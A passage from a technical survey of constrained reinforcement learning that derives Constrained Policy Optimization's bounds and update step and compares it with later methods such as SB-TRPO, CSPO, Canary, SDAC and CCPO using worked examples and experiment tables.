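$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\rho^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of the states that π′ visits, with more weight on earlier visits, and the advantages are computed for the old policy π. An action's cost advantage is the average of $c+\gamma V_C^\pi(s')-V_C^\pi(s)$, the cost of the step plus the change in expected future cost. In the discounted sum over an episode of π′, all the values cancel except the one for the starting state, which leaves the cost return of π′ minus the expected cost of π.

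The robot's long stride has a tilt-cost advantage of 0.8. Suppose the old policy almost never took this stride, and the new policy differs only in always taking it in one pose. If that pose makes up 2% of the states the new policy visits and γ = 0.99, the expected tilt cost rises by 100 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6.

The agent can't compute this, because the 2% depends on a policy it hasn't run. CPO averages over the states in the old data instead. If the pose makes up only 1% of those states, the estimated rise is 0.8, half the true figure. This estimate, called the surrogate, has the right value and gradient at π′ = π but becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge.

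Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\, m_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big].$$

$D_{TV}(s)$, the total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities in state s. $m_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. The proof first bounds how far the two state distributions can differ. A changed action probability shifts the distribution of the next state, and the shift can persist for the rest of the episode, which is why there is a second factor of 1/(1−γ). The proof then assumes that every shifted visit lands where the averaged advantage is worst. This bound uses the policy change averaged over visited states, which an agent can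 estimate from its data, whereas earlier bounds of this kind used the largest change in any state.

However, the bound is very loose. In the stride example, it allows an error of about 158, while the actual error is 0.8 and no policy can have a tilt cost above 100.

### The update and its worst case

One could add the error term to every estimated cost and subtract a similar term from the estimated reward. Starting from a safe policy, every later policy would then be safe and the reward would never fall. But with discount factors near 1, the steps would be tiny. CPO drops the error terms and limits the size of the step with a trust region:

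$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_R^{\pi}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_{C_i}^{\pi}\big]\le d_i\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad \overline{D}_{KL}(\pi',\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality), so the trust region also limits the error. The new policy satisfies

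$$J_{C_i}(\pi')\le d_i+\frac{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\gamma\, m_i}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $m_i$ is the $m_C$ of the i-th cost. Because of the square root, a trust region a quarter of the size only halves the first factor. The factor $m_i$ is zero if the policy doesn't change, since advantages average to zero under the policy they belong to. But the trust region limits only the average change, so the policy can still change a great deal in a rarely visited state, and $m_i$ can be large there.

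In the original experiments γ was 0.995 and ε was 0.01, which makes the last term about 5,600 times $m_i$. An $m_i$ of 0.01 would allow a cost 56 above the limit, when the limits were 10 or lower. To guarantee an excess below 1 for the same $m_i$, the trust region would have to be more than 3,000 times smaller. The formula helps explain what drives violations, but it gives little practical assurance.

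The bound does show that violations needn't build up over successive updates, because CPO remeasures each cost and aims for $d_i$ every time. But it assumes exact solutions and advantages. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the bound leaves out estimation errors and, for a fixed trust region, loosens without limit as γ approaches 1. A similar bound on the loss of reward holds only if the current policy meets its limits, because the proof compares the new policy with keeping the current one.

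### Solving for the step

A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters, which makes the exact problem impractical. For a small change g in the parameters, the reward and costs are roughly linear and the KL divergence is roughly ½gᵀFg. Let w be the gradient of the expected return, $b_i$ the gradient of the i-th expected cost, and $e_i=J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit. CPO then solves

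$$\max_g\ w^\top g\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_i+b_i^\top g\le 0\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad \tfrac12\, g^\top F g\le\varepsilon .$$

The trust region is an ellipsoid, and each limit cuts off part of it with a plane. The solution is the point in the remaining piece furthest in the direction of w.

To find it, CPO gives each cost limit a multiplier $\lambda_i$ and the trust region a multiplier κ. (Achiam and colleagues write ν for the cost multipliers and λ for κ.) Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the step

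$$g=\frac1\kappa\,F^{-1}\Big(w-\sum_i\lambda_i b_i\Big).$$

Putting this back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem, which has only N + 1 unknowns:

$$\min_{\kappa>0,\ \lambda\ge0}\ \frac{1}{2\kappa}\,(w-B\lambda)^\top F^{-1}(w-B\lambda)-\lambda^\top e+\kappa\varepsilon ,$$

where the columns of B are the cost gradients. The original paper has κε/2 as the last term, which fits a trust region defined without the factor ½. OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, repeats the mismatch. F is too large to invert, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds $F^{-1}w$ and each $F^{-1}b_i$ from repeated multiplications by F.

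With one limit there is a direct formula. Let $q=w^\top F^{-1}w$, $r=w^\top F^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top F^{-1}b$. If the limit restricts the step, then

$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\varepsilon-e^2/s}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{r+\kappa e}{s}.$$

Otherwise λ is zero and CPO takes the ordinary natural-gradient step.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, F is the identity matrix and ε = 0.005, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. The reward gradient is (10, 10) and the cost gradient is (10, 0), so raising the first parameter increases both reward and cost, while raising the second increases only the reward.

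| Current cost | Change in the two parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 below the limit | (0.071, 0.071) | 0 |
| 0.6 below | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.25 |
| At the limit | (0, 0.1) | 1 |
| 0.6 above | (−0.06, 0.08) | 1.75 |
| 1.2 above | (−0.1, 0), recovery step | none |

CPO recalculates λ at every update, choosing the value at which that step just meets the limit. When the cost is 0.6 above the limit, λ is immediately 1.75. A learned multiplier with a step size of 0.1 would rise by only 0.06, however steep the cost gradient. CPO's λ also can't build up during a long violation and then remain too high, and it has no learning rate to tune. The formula for g has the same form as a natural-gradient step in a Lagrangian method, so the two methods differ only in how they set λ.

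Because the linear and quadratic approximations aren't exact, CPO then runs a backtracking line search, which checks the proposed policy against the sampled data and shortens the step until the policy passes. OmniSafe's version accepts a KL divergence of up to 1.5 times the target and requires that the estimated cost rise by no more than the remaining slack. If the cost is already above the limit, there is no slack, so the check only requires that the cost not rise, whereas the update as derived has to bring it back to the limit.

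### Recovery, and where it stops being defined

In the last row of the table, no step inside the trust region brings the cost back to its limit. CPO then ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$g=-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{b^\top F^{-1}b}}\;F^{-1}b .$$

The pattern in the table continues as the excess approaches 1, with λ growing without bound and the ordinary step turning towards the recovery direction.

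In principle, CPO handles any number of limits, each of which adds a linear constraint to the small problem and a multiplier to the dual. But Achiam and colleagues give their pseudocode and recovery formula for only one constraint, and the formula contains a single cost gradient. Suppose the robot's tilt limit requires the first parameter to fall by 0.06 and its foot-timing limit requires the same parameter to rise by 0.06. Either change fits inside the trust region, but no step achieves both, and a recovery step for one cost raises the other. Kim, Lee and Oh's method, SDAC, has a separate rule for such cases.

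In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) build the limits into the trust region. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a term for each constraint to the KL divergence, which keeps the region away from unsafe policies. When a policy is already unsafe, C-TRPO uses CPO's cost-only recovery.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task, each with one constraint. In Circle, the agent earns the most reward by running fast around a circle with a radius of 10 or 15. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step taken more than 2.5 or 3 units to the left or right of the centre, so it can't safely follow the whole circle. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" trained on both tasks, and a humanoid trained only on Circle. The cost limit in Circle was 5 for the point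 mass and 10 for the ant and humanoid. In Gather, it was 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant. A limit of 0.1 allows roughly one bomb every ten episodes.

The main baseline was a Lagrangian method with a learned multiplier and the same trust-region steps as CPO, which isolates the effect of solving for λ. In learning curves averaged over five or ten runs, CPO moved almost directly to the limit in all five settings and then stayed close to it. The baseline usually reached a safe policy but often overshot or undershot the limit on the way. With the ant in Circle, it roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when the agent learned to run and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

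Fixed penalties were also hard to set. For the ant in Circle, a policy trained with a weight of 1 on the cost earned reward but incurred an enormous cost, while one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

In every test of CPO except the point mass in Gather, Achiam and colleagues increased each step's cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. Most of the main learning curves therefore show this stricter cost rather than the real one. In a separate comparison, CPO still came close to the real limit without this addition. Although CPO has no multiplier to tune, the ant and the humanoid needed a different setting for estimating cost advantages, because the usual one exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps.

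### When the limit is zero: SB-TRPO

If any cost at all counts as a failure, the natural limit is zero. An agent that learns by trial and error rarely has a cost of exactly zero, so CPO can spend most of its training in recovery and learn little about the task. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give an example in which CPO never learns the best policy. From the starting state, an agent can move to a second state, where one action earns a reward and the other risks a cost. The best policy moves to the second state and always picks the safe action. But at first the agent sometimes picks the risky action, and CPO's recovery steps never make the agent more likely to enter the second state, so the policy becomes safe by avoiding that state altogether.

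At each update, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) works out the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, requires only a fixed fraction of it, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. It has no recovery phase. If the current cost is 8 and the lowest reachable cost is 6, a fraction of 0.75 requires a new cost of at most 6.5. With a fraction of 1, SB-TRPO becomes CPO with a cost limit of zero.

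For finite problems and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that any fraction below 1 leads to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward among the policies with that cost. The practical algorithm uses a cruder update. It calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them with just enough weight on the cost step to achieve the required reduction. In the two-parameter example, the mixture for a fraction of 0.75 is about (−0.075, 0.010), while the exact solution is (−0.075, 0.066), so the mixture misses much of the possible increase in reward. Wagner and colleagues accept this because the exact calculation is numerically fragile for large networks.

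The tests of SB-TRPO against CPO and other methods used Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with the cost limit set to zero and five runs per task. "Safe reward" below is the average return when every episode with any cost counts as 0.

| Task | Safe reward, SB-TRPO | Safe reward, CPO | Cost-free episodes, SB-TRPO | Cost-free episodes, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
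| Point Push | 0.33 | −1.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Car Push | 0.38 | −1.3 | 71% | 93% |
| Point Goal | 1.6 | −1.3 | 68% | 86% |
| Car Goal | 1.4 | −0.73 | 66% | 82% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 | 880 | 100% | 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 | −3.8 | 98% | 99% |

On Car Circle and Swimmer Velocity, SB-TRPO earned far more reward than CPO at almost the same level of safety. On Car Push and the two Goal tasks it was clearly less safe, incurring a cost in roughly a third of episodes. That is a poor result for a method aimed at constraints that the agent must never break, although CPO's policies on these tasks were of little use either. SB-TRPO also doesn't directly support cost limits above zero.

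### A faster correction for a learned multiplier: CSPO

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, return to a learned multiplier and add a correction that acts as soon as the policy breaks its limit. They start from the shortest parameter change that would bring the cost back to its limit if the cost were linear. The length of this change is the excess e divided by the length of the cost gradient b, so a steeper cost calls for a smaller correction. For example, when the cost is 0.6 too high, the change has length 0.06 if the gradient has length 10, and 0.6 if the gradient has length 1.

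CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) builds this into the weight on the cost:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\omega\,\frac{\max(e,0)}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove. The algorithm learns λ in the usual way and recalculates the second term from the current violation. That term vanishes when the policy is safe, so the constrained problem keeps the same solutions. CSPO needs no Fisher matrix and takes PPO-style steps, which makes it cheaper than CPO. With several limits, each cost gets its own correction, but Belouadah and colleagues leave the development of that version to future work.

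CSPO was tested on Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. On PointButton it had a return of 10.15 at a cost of 24.4, compared with CPO's 7.02 at 25.0. Its other gains in return were proportionally smaller: 3,232 against 3,056 on Ant, 6,497 against 6,213 on Humanoid, and 23.79 against 22.58 on PointGoal. CPO's average cost was somewhat above the limit on PointGoal (26.9), CarGoal (27.4) and Hopper (28.1), and well above it on CarButton (33.3). CSPO's average cost was below 25 on all of these.

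Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since Belouadah and colleagues used ω = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. On HalfCheetah, C-TRPO had a return of 2,749 and CSPO had 2,008, at nearly the same cost.

CPO looks too cautious in the SB-TRPO tests and slightly unsafe in these, probably because the cost limits differ. With a limit of 25, CPO can usually find a step that it estimates will meet the limit, so it settles at the boundary, where small errors push the cost over. With a limit of zero, it keeps going back to recovery steps.

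### Why the limits apply only to averages

CPO's predictions depend on the cancellation in the performance-difference identity, which requires the cost return to be a discounted sum of per-step costs. The CVaR of the total cost is not such a sum, so it has no per-step advantage to average. *TRC* (2023), which develops a trust-region method for CVaR, accordingly describes CPO's problem as "expectation-constrained".

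One way around this is to assign a separate cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose total cost exceeds a limit. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the limit, which CPO can handle. But with a target probability of 2%, the estimates are noisy for the same reason as estimates of CVaR at high levels.

Tangri and Calliess use the variance instead. The square of a total isn't a sum of ordinary per-step costs either, but it can be written as one if the state includes y, the cost accumulated so far. Without discounting, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc to the square. For example, costs of 3 and then 2 add 9 and 16, which makes 25, the square of 5. With discounting, the state also needs the current discount factor. With this larger state, CPO's surrogates and worst-case bound extend to the variance.

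Their method, Canary, turns the mean μ and variance v into a limit on tail risk with Cantelli's inequality. For any limit ℓ above the mean,

$$P(G_C\ge\ell)\le\frac{v}{v+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

The inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, so it is often pessimistic. The erratic policy, for example, has a mean of 4 and a variance of 384. For a limit of 50, the inequality gives a bound of 15.4%, while the true probability is 4%.

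Canary also extends the recovery step to its two constraints by putting them in order. If one step can't bring the average cost within the limit, Canary lowers only the average. If one step can do that but can't also satisfy the Cantelli constraint, Canary reduces the violation of that constraint while keeping the estimated average within the limit. This order makes sense because Cantelli's inequality applies only when the average is below the limit. Constraints on tilt, body height and foot timing have no such natural order.

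In tests with 30 runs per task, the target was to exceed the limit in at most 2% of episodes. CPO with the 0-or-1 cost exceeded it in 3.0% of episodes with a battery-powered ant, 6.0% on a navigation task and 4.1% on an icy grid. Canary exceeded it in only 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, but earned much lower returns than CPO (81 against 203 with the ant, 4.0 against 12.1 in navigation and 0.67 against 0.96 on the grid). Some of that loss comes from meeting a target that CPO missed. On the navigation task, however, CVaR-CPO met the target as often as Canary, in 87% of runs, and had a higher average return of 6.4.

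## Several constraints in one update: SDAC and later methods

CPO can include several limits in its small problem, but its recovery step corrects only one, and all the limits apply to average costs. The safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) of Kim, Lee and Oh is also a trust-region method. It replaces each average cost with an estimate of tail risk, and when the policy violates several limits, it is designed to correct them all in the same update.

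### Tail risk from a mean and a standard deviation

SDAC limits the quantity

$$M_i(\pi)=\mu_i+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{v_i}\ \le\ d_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean and variance of the i-th cost return. (Kim, Lee and Oh use the opposite convention for α, so their 0.25 is 0.75 here.) If cost returns follow a normal distribution, $M_i$ is exactly their CVaR. At α = 0 the second term vanishes and the limit applies to the average.

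WCSAC uses the same expression separately for each state-action pair. SDAC applies it to the cost return over all starting states, so differences between starting states count as risk. In the earlier example, where the cost return is either 0 or 8 depending on the starting state, SDAC's estimate at α = 0.75 is 9.1, a little above the true CVaR of 8.

A trust-region update requires predicting how a policy change would affect $M_i$. The variance is the mean of the squared cost return minus the square of the mean cost return, so SDAC predicts both the mean and the mean square. It predicts the mean in much the same way as CPO. For the mean square, it estimates how each action changes the expected square of the cost still to come.

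That second prediction omits a term. When the accumulated cost is y, a further cost c adds 2yc + c² to the squared total, but SDAC's formula leaves out the 2yc. Canary keeps y in the state so that it can include this term. For the robot that stumbles in a quarter of its episodes, at a cost of 20, and then walks carefully at a cost of 1, switching to fast walking at a cost of 5 adds 4 to every total. The standard deviation stays at 8.7, so $M$ rises by 4. SDAC's formula wrongly predicts that the standard deviation will fall to 5.9 and that $M$ will rise by only 0.5. The next update measures the risk afresh, which keeps such errors from accumulating, but the gradient omits the same term.

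### A less biased critic

SDAC gets the mean and the squared return from a distributional critic with 25 quantiles. Such critics usually train on a one-step target, which is the cost just observed plus γ times the critic's own predicted distribution for the next state. This target has little noise, but it includes the critic's errors. A target built from the next 50 observed costs depends less on the critic but is noisier.

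TD(λ), a standard method, averages over targets of all lengths instead of choosing one, with weights that are multiplied by λ for each extra step. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, not a Lagrange multiplier. SDAC uses λ = 0.97, which gives an average length of about 33 steps.

Kim, Lee and Oh extend the idea from averages to whole distributions. Their algorithm works backwards through a stored episode. At each step it takes the target distribution of the following step, multiplies its values by γ, adds the current cost and mixes the result with the one-step target. It then compresses the mixture into 50 quantiles to save memory. Because the stored actions come from older policies, it reweights the longer targets by how likely the current policy is to choose the same actions. Kim, Lee and Oh prove that repeating this step leads to the true distribution of returns if the problem is finite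 and the critic has unlimited quantiles.

In a two-state test problem, the distance between the predicted and true distributions after 25 rounds was 2.84 with one-step targets, 0.92 with λ = 0.9 and 1.11 with λ = 1. Results also varied far more with λ = 1. On a navigation task, a higher λ led to fewer violations but less reward.

Low bias doesn't help with very rare events, though. The 25 quantiles are at levels of 2%, 6% and so on up to 98%. If 1% of episodes have an accident with a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, a perfectly trained critic sets every quantile to 0, so the estimated mean and standard deviation are also 0.

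### When the limits share no step

If some policy in the trust region appears to meet every limit, SDAC takes the one with the highest estimated reward. As in CPO, the calculation treats the limits as linear. It can fail because the limits are too far away to reach in one update or because they contradict each other. For example, if two risks have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and both are too high, no step lowers both, however large the trust region.

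Partial conflict is a less extreme case. Suppose the trust region has a radius of 0.1, as in the earlier two-parameter example, and the two risks have gradients (10, 0) and (−8, 6). If both risks are far above their limits, repairing the first alone lowers it by 1 but raises the second by 0.8. Repairing the second at the next update lowers it by 1 but raises the first by 0.8, so each risk has fallen by only 0.2 after two updates.

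SDAC's remedy, gradient integration, looks for the smallest step that makes progress on every broken limit:

$$\min_g\ \tfrac12\, g^\top F g\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i^\top g+c_i\le 0\ \text{ for all } i,$$

$$c_i=\min\Big(\sqrt{2\varepsilon\, b_i^\top F^{-1}b_i}\,,\ e_i+\zeta\Big).$$

This is a quadratic programme, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Here $b_i$ is the gradient of $M_i$, $e_i$ is the amount by which $M_i$ exceeds its limit, and ζ is a safety margin. The step must reduce $M_i$ by $c_i$. The square root caps $c_i$ at the largest reduction that any step in the trust region could achieve for that risk alone. If $M_i$ is far enough below its limit, $c_i$ is negative and the risk may rise a little. When the solution lies outside the trust region, SDAC shortens the step to fit and keeps its direction.

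In the example, each risk has to fall by 1. The smallest step that does this is (−0.1, −0.3), which SDAC shortens to (−0.032, −0.095). Both risks then fall by 0.32 after one update and by 0.63 after two, compared with 0.2 after two updates that repair them in turn.

The cap on $c_i$ also stops a risk with large gradients from dominating. Measuring the second cost in units a hundred times smaller would make its gradient and its excess a hundred times larger, but the step would stay the same as long as the cap applies.

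### What the convergence proof assumes

Kim, Lee and Oh prove that gradient integration brings the policy within all limits after finitely many updates if the trust region is small enough. They assume that each risk is a smooth convex function of the policy's parameters, that the Fisher matrix has no eigenvalues near zero, and that some policy meets every limit by more than the margin ζ.

Convexity rules out the contradiction above. A convex function never lies below its linear approximation, so if a safe policy exists, the step towards it satisfies all the linear conditions and the quadratic programme has a solution. If two broken limits had exactly opposed gradients, no policy could meet both.

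The risks of neural-network policies are not convex. The constraint on the robot's tilt may require a shorter stride and the constraint on its foot timing a longer one, even though a quite different gait would satisfy both. The quadratic programme can then have no solution, and SDAC has no rule for that case.

The proof also doesn't cover the robot experiments for a simpler reason. The experiments set the margin ζ equal to the thresholds for tilt and height, so the theorem applies only if some policy has negative risk, which is impossible when costs are never negative. A smaller margin would fix this but require a smaller trust region. Kim, Lee and Oh also don't prove that gradient integration is faster than repairing one limit at a time. Their worst-case bounds suggest that it is, but only if the advantages follow a normal distribution, which they acknowledge isn't the case.

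### Tests on walking robots

The main test was the three-limit walking task described earlier, on the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie. The baselines were CPO, WCSAC and OffTRC, an earlier trust-region method by two of the same researchers. CPO and OffTRC corrected limit violations one at a time. Each method had five training runs per robot.

SDAC earned the most reward and had the fewest violations on all three robots. It met all the limits in roughly half as many steps as the next-best method (the average ratio was 1.93). WCSAC exceeded the limits and earned the least reward. Kim, Lee and Oh attribute this to its multipliers.

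All methods ran with α = 0 in these tests, so the limits applied only to averages. The tests therefore cover several constraints but not several *risk* constraints. The factor of 1.93 is also partly due to SDAC's different critic. A separate comparison on Cassie isolates the effect of gradient integration by replacing it with a version that corrects tilt, height and foot timing in that order. Gradient integration met all the limits sooner and with steadier learning curves, although the paper shows this only in graphs.

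A separate experiment tested the tail-risk limits on four navigation tasks with a single constraint. At α = 0.75, SDAC met the limit on every task and had 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. At α = 0, it settled at the limit on three tasks and exceeded it on the fourth, in which a simulated car has to press buttons. On that task, the stricter setting, α = 0.75, gave the fewest violations and the highest reward. WCSAC's costs barely changed with α, which fits the difference between averaging separate risks and measuring the risk of the whole return.

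Kim, Lee and Oh also tried tuning a penalty for each cost instead of imposing constraints. They used an automated search to test 63 sets of weights for TQC, a standard algorithm without constraints, on Mini-Cheetah. With the best five sets, TQC had difficulty bringing the height cost below the limit that SDAC met. But the search selected weights for high task reward, not safety, so this is a weak test of what tuning could achieve.

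Training on Mini-Cheetah took 8.4 hours with SDAC, compared with 6.5 for OffTRC, 16.4 for WCSAC and 2.0 for CPO. The computation for gradient integration grows with the square of the number of constraints, so it has little effect on training time with three constraints but could add a lot with fifty.

### Is mean plus standard deviation a measure of risk?

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) object that constraints on the mean plus standard deviation reduce uncertainty, not specifically risk, because that sum isn't a coherent risk measure. Kim, Lee and Oh list the same limitation.

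SDAC's risk estimate violates monotonicity, under which a policy whose cost is never higher than another's should not have a higher risk. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 10, and another has a cost of 10 in three quarters of episodes and zero in the rest. At α = 0.75, both have a CVaR of 10, but SDAC estimates 10 for the first and 13 for the second. With a limit of 11, SDAC would accept the first policy and reject the better second one, because its estimate counts unusually low costs as risk.

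Underestimates are more dangerous, and the formula makes a large one for the erratic policy at α = 0.96. Using a larger multiple of the standard deviation would prevent this. For every distribution, CVaR is at most the mean plus $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ standard deviations, and here that bound equals the true value, 100. But at α = 0.75 the bound is 38 and the true value is only 16, so a method that used the bound would often be too cautious.

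SDAC does have the advantage of simplicity, since it needs no risk parameter β and no accumulated cost in the state. Kim, Lee and Oh avoided CVaR because the auxiliary variable had made training unstable in earlier experiments. Their shortcut seems reasonable where a cost builds up from many small, largely independent events, since such totals are often close to normal. It is a poor fit for rare falls or crashes, which are the main reason for limiting the tail.

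### Objective Suppression: less reward where danger is high

Zhou and colleagues took another approach in 2024. They limit the expected number of future violations in every state the agent can reach, instead of averaging over all episodes. In principle, every state then needs its own multiplier for every constraint. Their method, Objective Suppression, replaces these multipliers with a fixed formula. It improves the policy with a policy gradient in which each action has the score

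$$e^{-\kappa\sum_i Q_{C_i}(s,a)}\;Q_R(s,a)-\sum_i w_i\,Q_{C_i}(s,a)^2 ,$$

where $Q_R$ and $Q_{C_i}$ are the expected future reward and violations, and κ and the $w_i$ are settings. With κ = 1 and expected violations of 0.1 and 0.2, the reward keeps 74% of its weight. With expected violations of 1 and 2, it keeps 5%, and the agent learns almost entirely from the penalties.

Zhou and colleagues combine this with Recovery RL, an older method in which a second policy takes over when an action looks too dangerous. The second policy also faces conflicting constraints. Their simulated ant had to avoid both hitting obstacles and collapsing. When avoiding collapse had a high weight, the recovery policy ignored obstacles, and when it had a low weight, the ant tended to collapse in front of them.

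| Task and method | Reward | Collisions | Second violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 (collapse) |
| Ant, with suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Ant, with suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Driving, Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 (out of lane) |
| Driving, with suppression | 83.2 | 0.08 | 13.0 |

In the driving simulator, suppression cut both kinds of violation by more than 60%, but the reward fell by a third, which Zhou and colleagues call a small decrease. A higher κ suppresses the reward more strongly and should make the agent more careful, yet in the ant experiments κ = 3 led to more collisions than κ = 1. On recorded data from real driving, a variant of the method reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone.

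A limit in every state is stricter than a limit on the overall average, because safe episodes can't offset a dangerous situation elsewhere. But it still limits an expected value, not the tail of the cost return. The formula also doesn't include a threshold, so the designer can only adjust κ and the weights and see how many violations result.

### Projecting onto each constraint: FPMCO

A projection replaces a policy that breaks a limit with the nearest policy that meets it. In *Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use projections to handle several constraints in a method called FPMCO (first-order projection-based multi-constraint optimisation). According to the publisher's summary (Frontiers Journals, 2026), FPMCO splits the problem into smaller ones and uses KL divergence to project onto the set of policies that each constraint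 allows. It uses only first-order gradients, so each update takes less computation than one that needs the Fisher matrix.

When a method projects onto one limit at a time, a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose two risks have gradients (10, 0) and (−8, 6), and each must fall by 1. Projecting onto the first limit and then the second leaves the first risk 0.44 higher than at the start. Repeating the two projections leads to a step that satisfies both limits, but SDAC's quadratic programme finds one directly.

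A summary from Frontiers Journals reports that FPMCO earned higher rewards than other algorithms while meeting several safety constraints on Safe Constrained Isaac Gym, a new set of robot tasks. The summary gives no figures and mentions no risk measure, so it is not evidence that FPMCO controls tail risk. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the problem into parts that need only first-order gradients, and its method outperformed the baselines on most tasks.

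### One merged danger signal: cone-constrained policy optimisation

*Gradient shaping for multi-constraint safe reinforcement learning* (2024) keeps the constraints separate and alters their gradients before combining them. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, instead merge all the constraints into one signal before computing any gradient. In each state, their method, CCPO, combines the sizes of all current violations into a number u between 0 and 1, with most weight on the largest. It then learns a long-run danger value U from

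$$U^\pi(s)=u(s)+\gamma\,\big(1-u(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(s')\big].$$

U is zero only if the policy never breaks a constraint from that state onward. If u is always 0 or 1, U depends only on when the first violation happens. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen after 10 steps gives U = 0.90, and one after 100 steps gives U = 0.37.

CCPO then has only two directions to combine, the one that raises reward fastest and the one that lowers danger fastest. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then adds the two remainders with weights that balance their sizes. In the two-parameter example from CPO, the reward direction is (10, 10) and the danger-reducing direction is (−10, 0). The remainders are (0, 10) and (−5, 5), and their weighted sum is about (−2.9, 7.1), which raises the reward and lowers the danger. The "cone" in the name is the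 set of all positive combinations of the remainders.

Hao and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a small enough step, every such update improves both quantities, however sharply the original directions conflict. The permitted step size doesn't depend on the angle between the directions, but the gains shrink as the directions become more opposed. If they are almost exactly opposed, CCPO follows only the direction that reduces danger.

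Merging the constraints hides conflicts between them without resolving them. If two broken constraints contribute equal and opposite terms to the merged gradient, the terms cancel. CCPO then finds no direction that reduces danger and follows the reward, while both constraints remain broken. The proof that the policy reaches nearly the lowest possible danger excludes this case by assuming a sizeable gradient wherever danger could still fall.

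In one experiment, a car had to brake before an obstacle. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the best possible. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the best. Hao and colleagues then ran four navigation tasks with five training runs each. PCRPO is an earlier method that also projects reward and safety gradients.

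| Task | Violation rate and return, CCPO | CPO | PCRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9%, 23.7 | 50.2%, 22.4 | 42.8%, 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 0.5%, 28.6 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 11.9%, 24.9 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 16.8%, 8.8 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5%, 13.9 | 26.1%, 17.7 | 6.6%, 15.2 |

CCPO gave up some return on RacecarGoal but did very well on the other tasks. The comparison with CPO needs some care because CPO uses its whole cost budget, while CCPO has no budget and reduces danger towards zero whenever it can. Braking involves only one constraint, and no experiment isolates a conflict between constraints.

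U, which Hao and colleagues call a measure of risk, is an expected value and can rank policies very differently from CVaR. If every violation counts in full and the first comes after 10 steps, a policy that wobbles slightly in every episode has a U of 0.90, while one that falls disastrously in 4% of episodes has a U of 0.04. Grading violations by size narrows this gap, but u cannot exceed 1, which limits how much even the worst catastrophe can raise the average.

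## Spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation: splitting the problem in two

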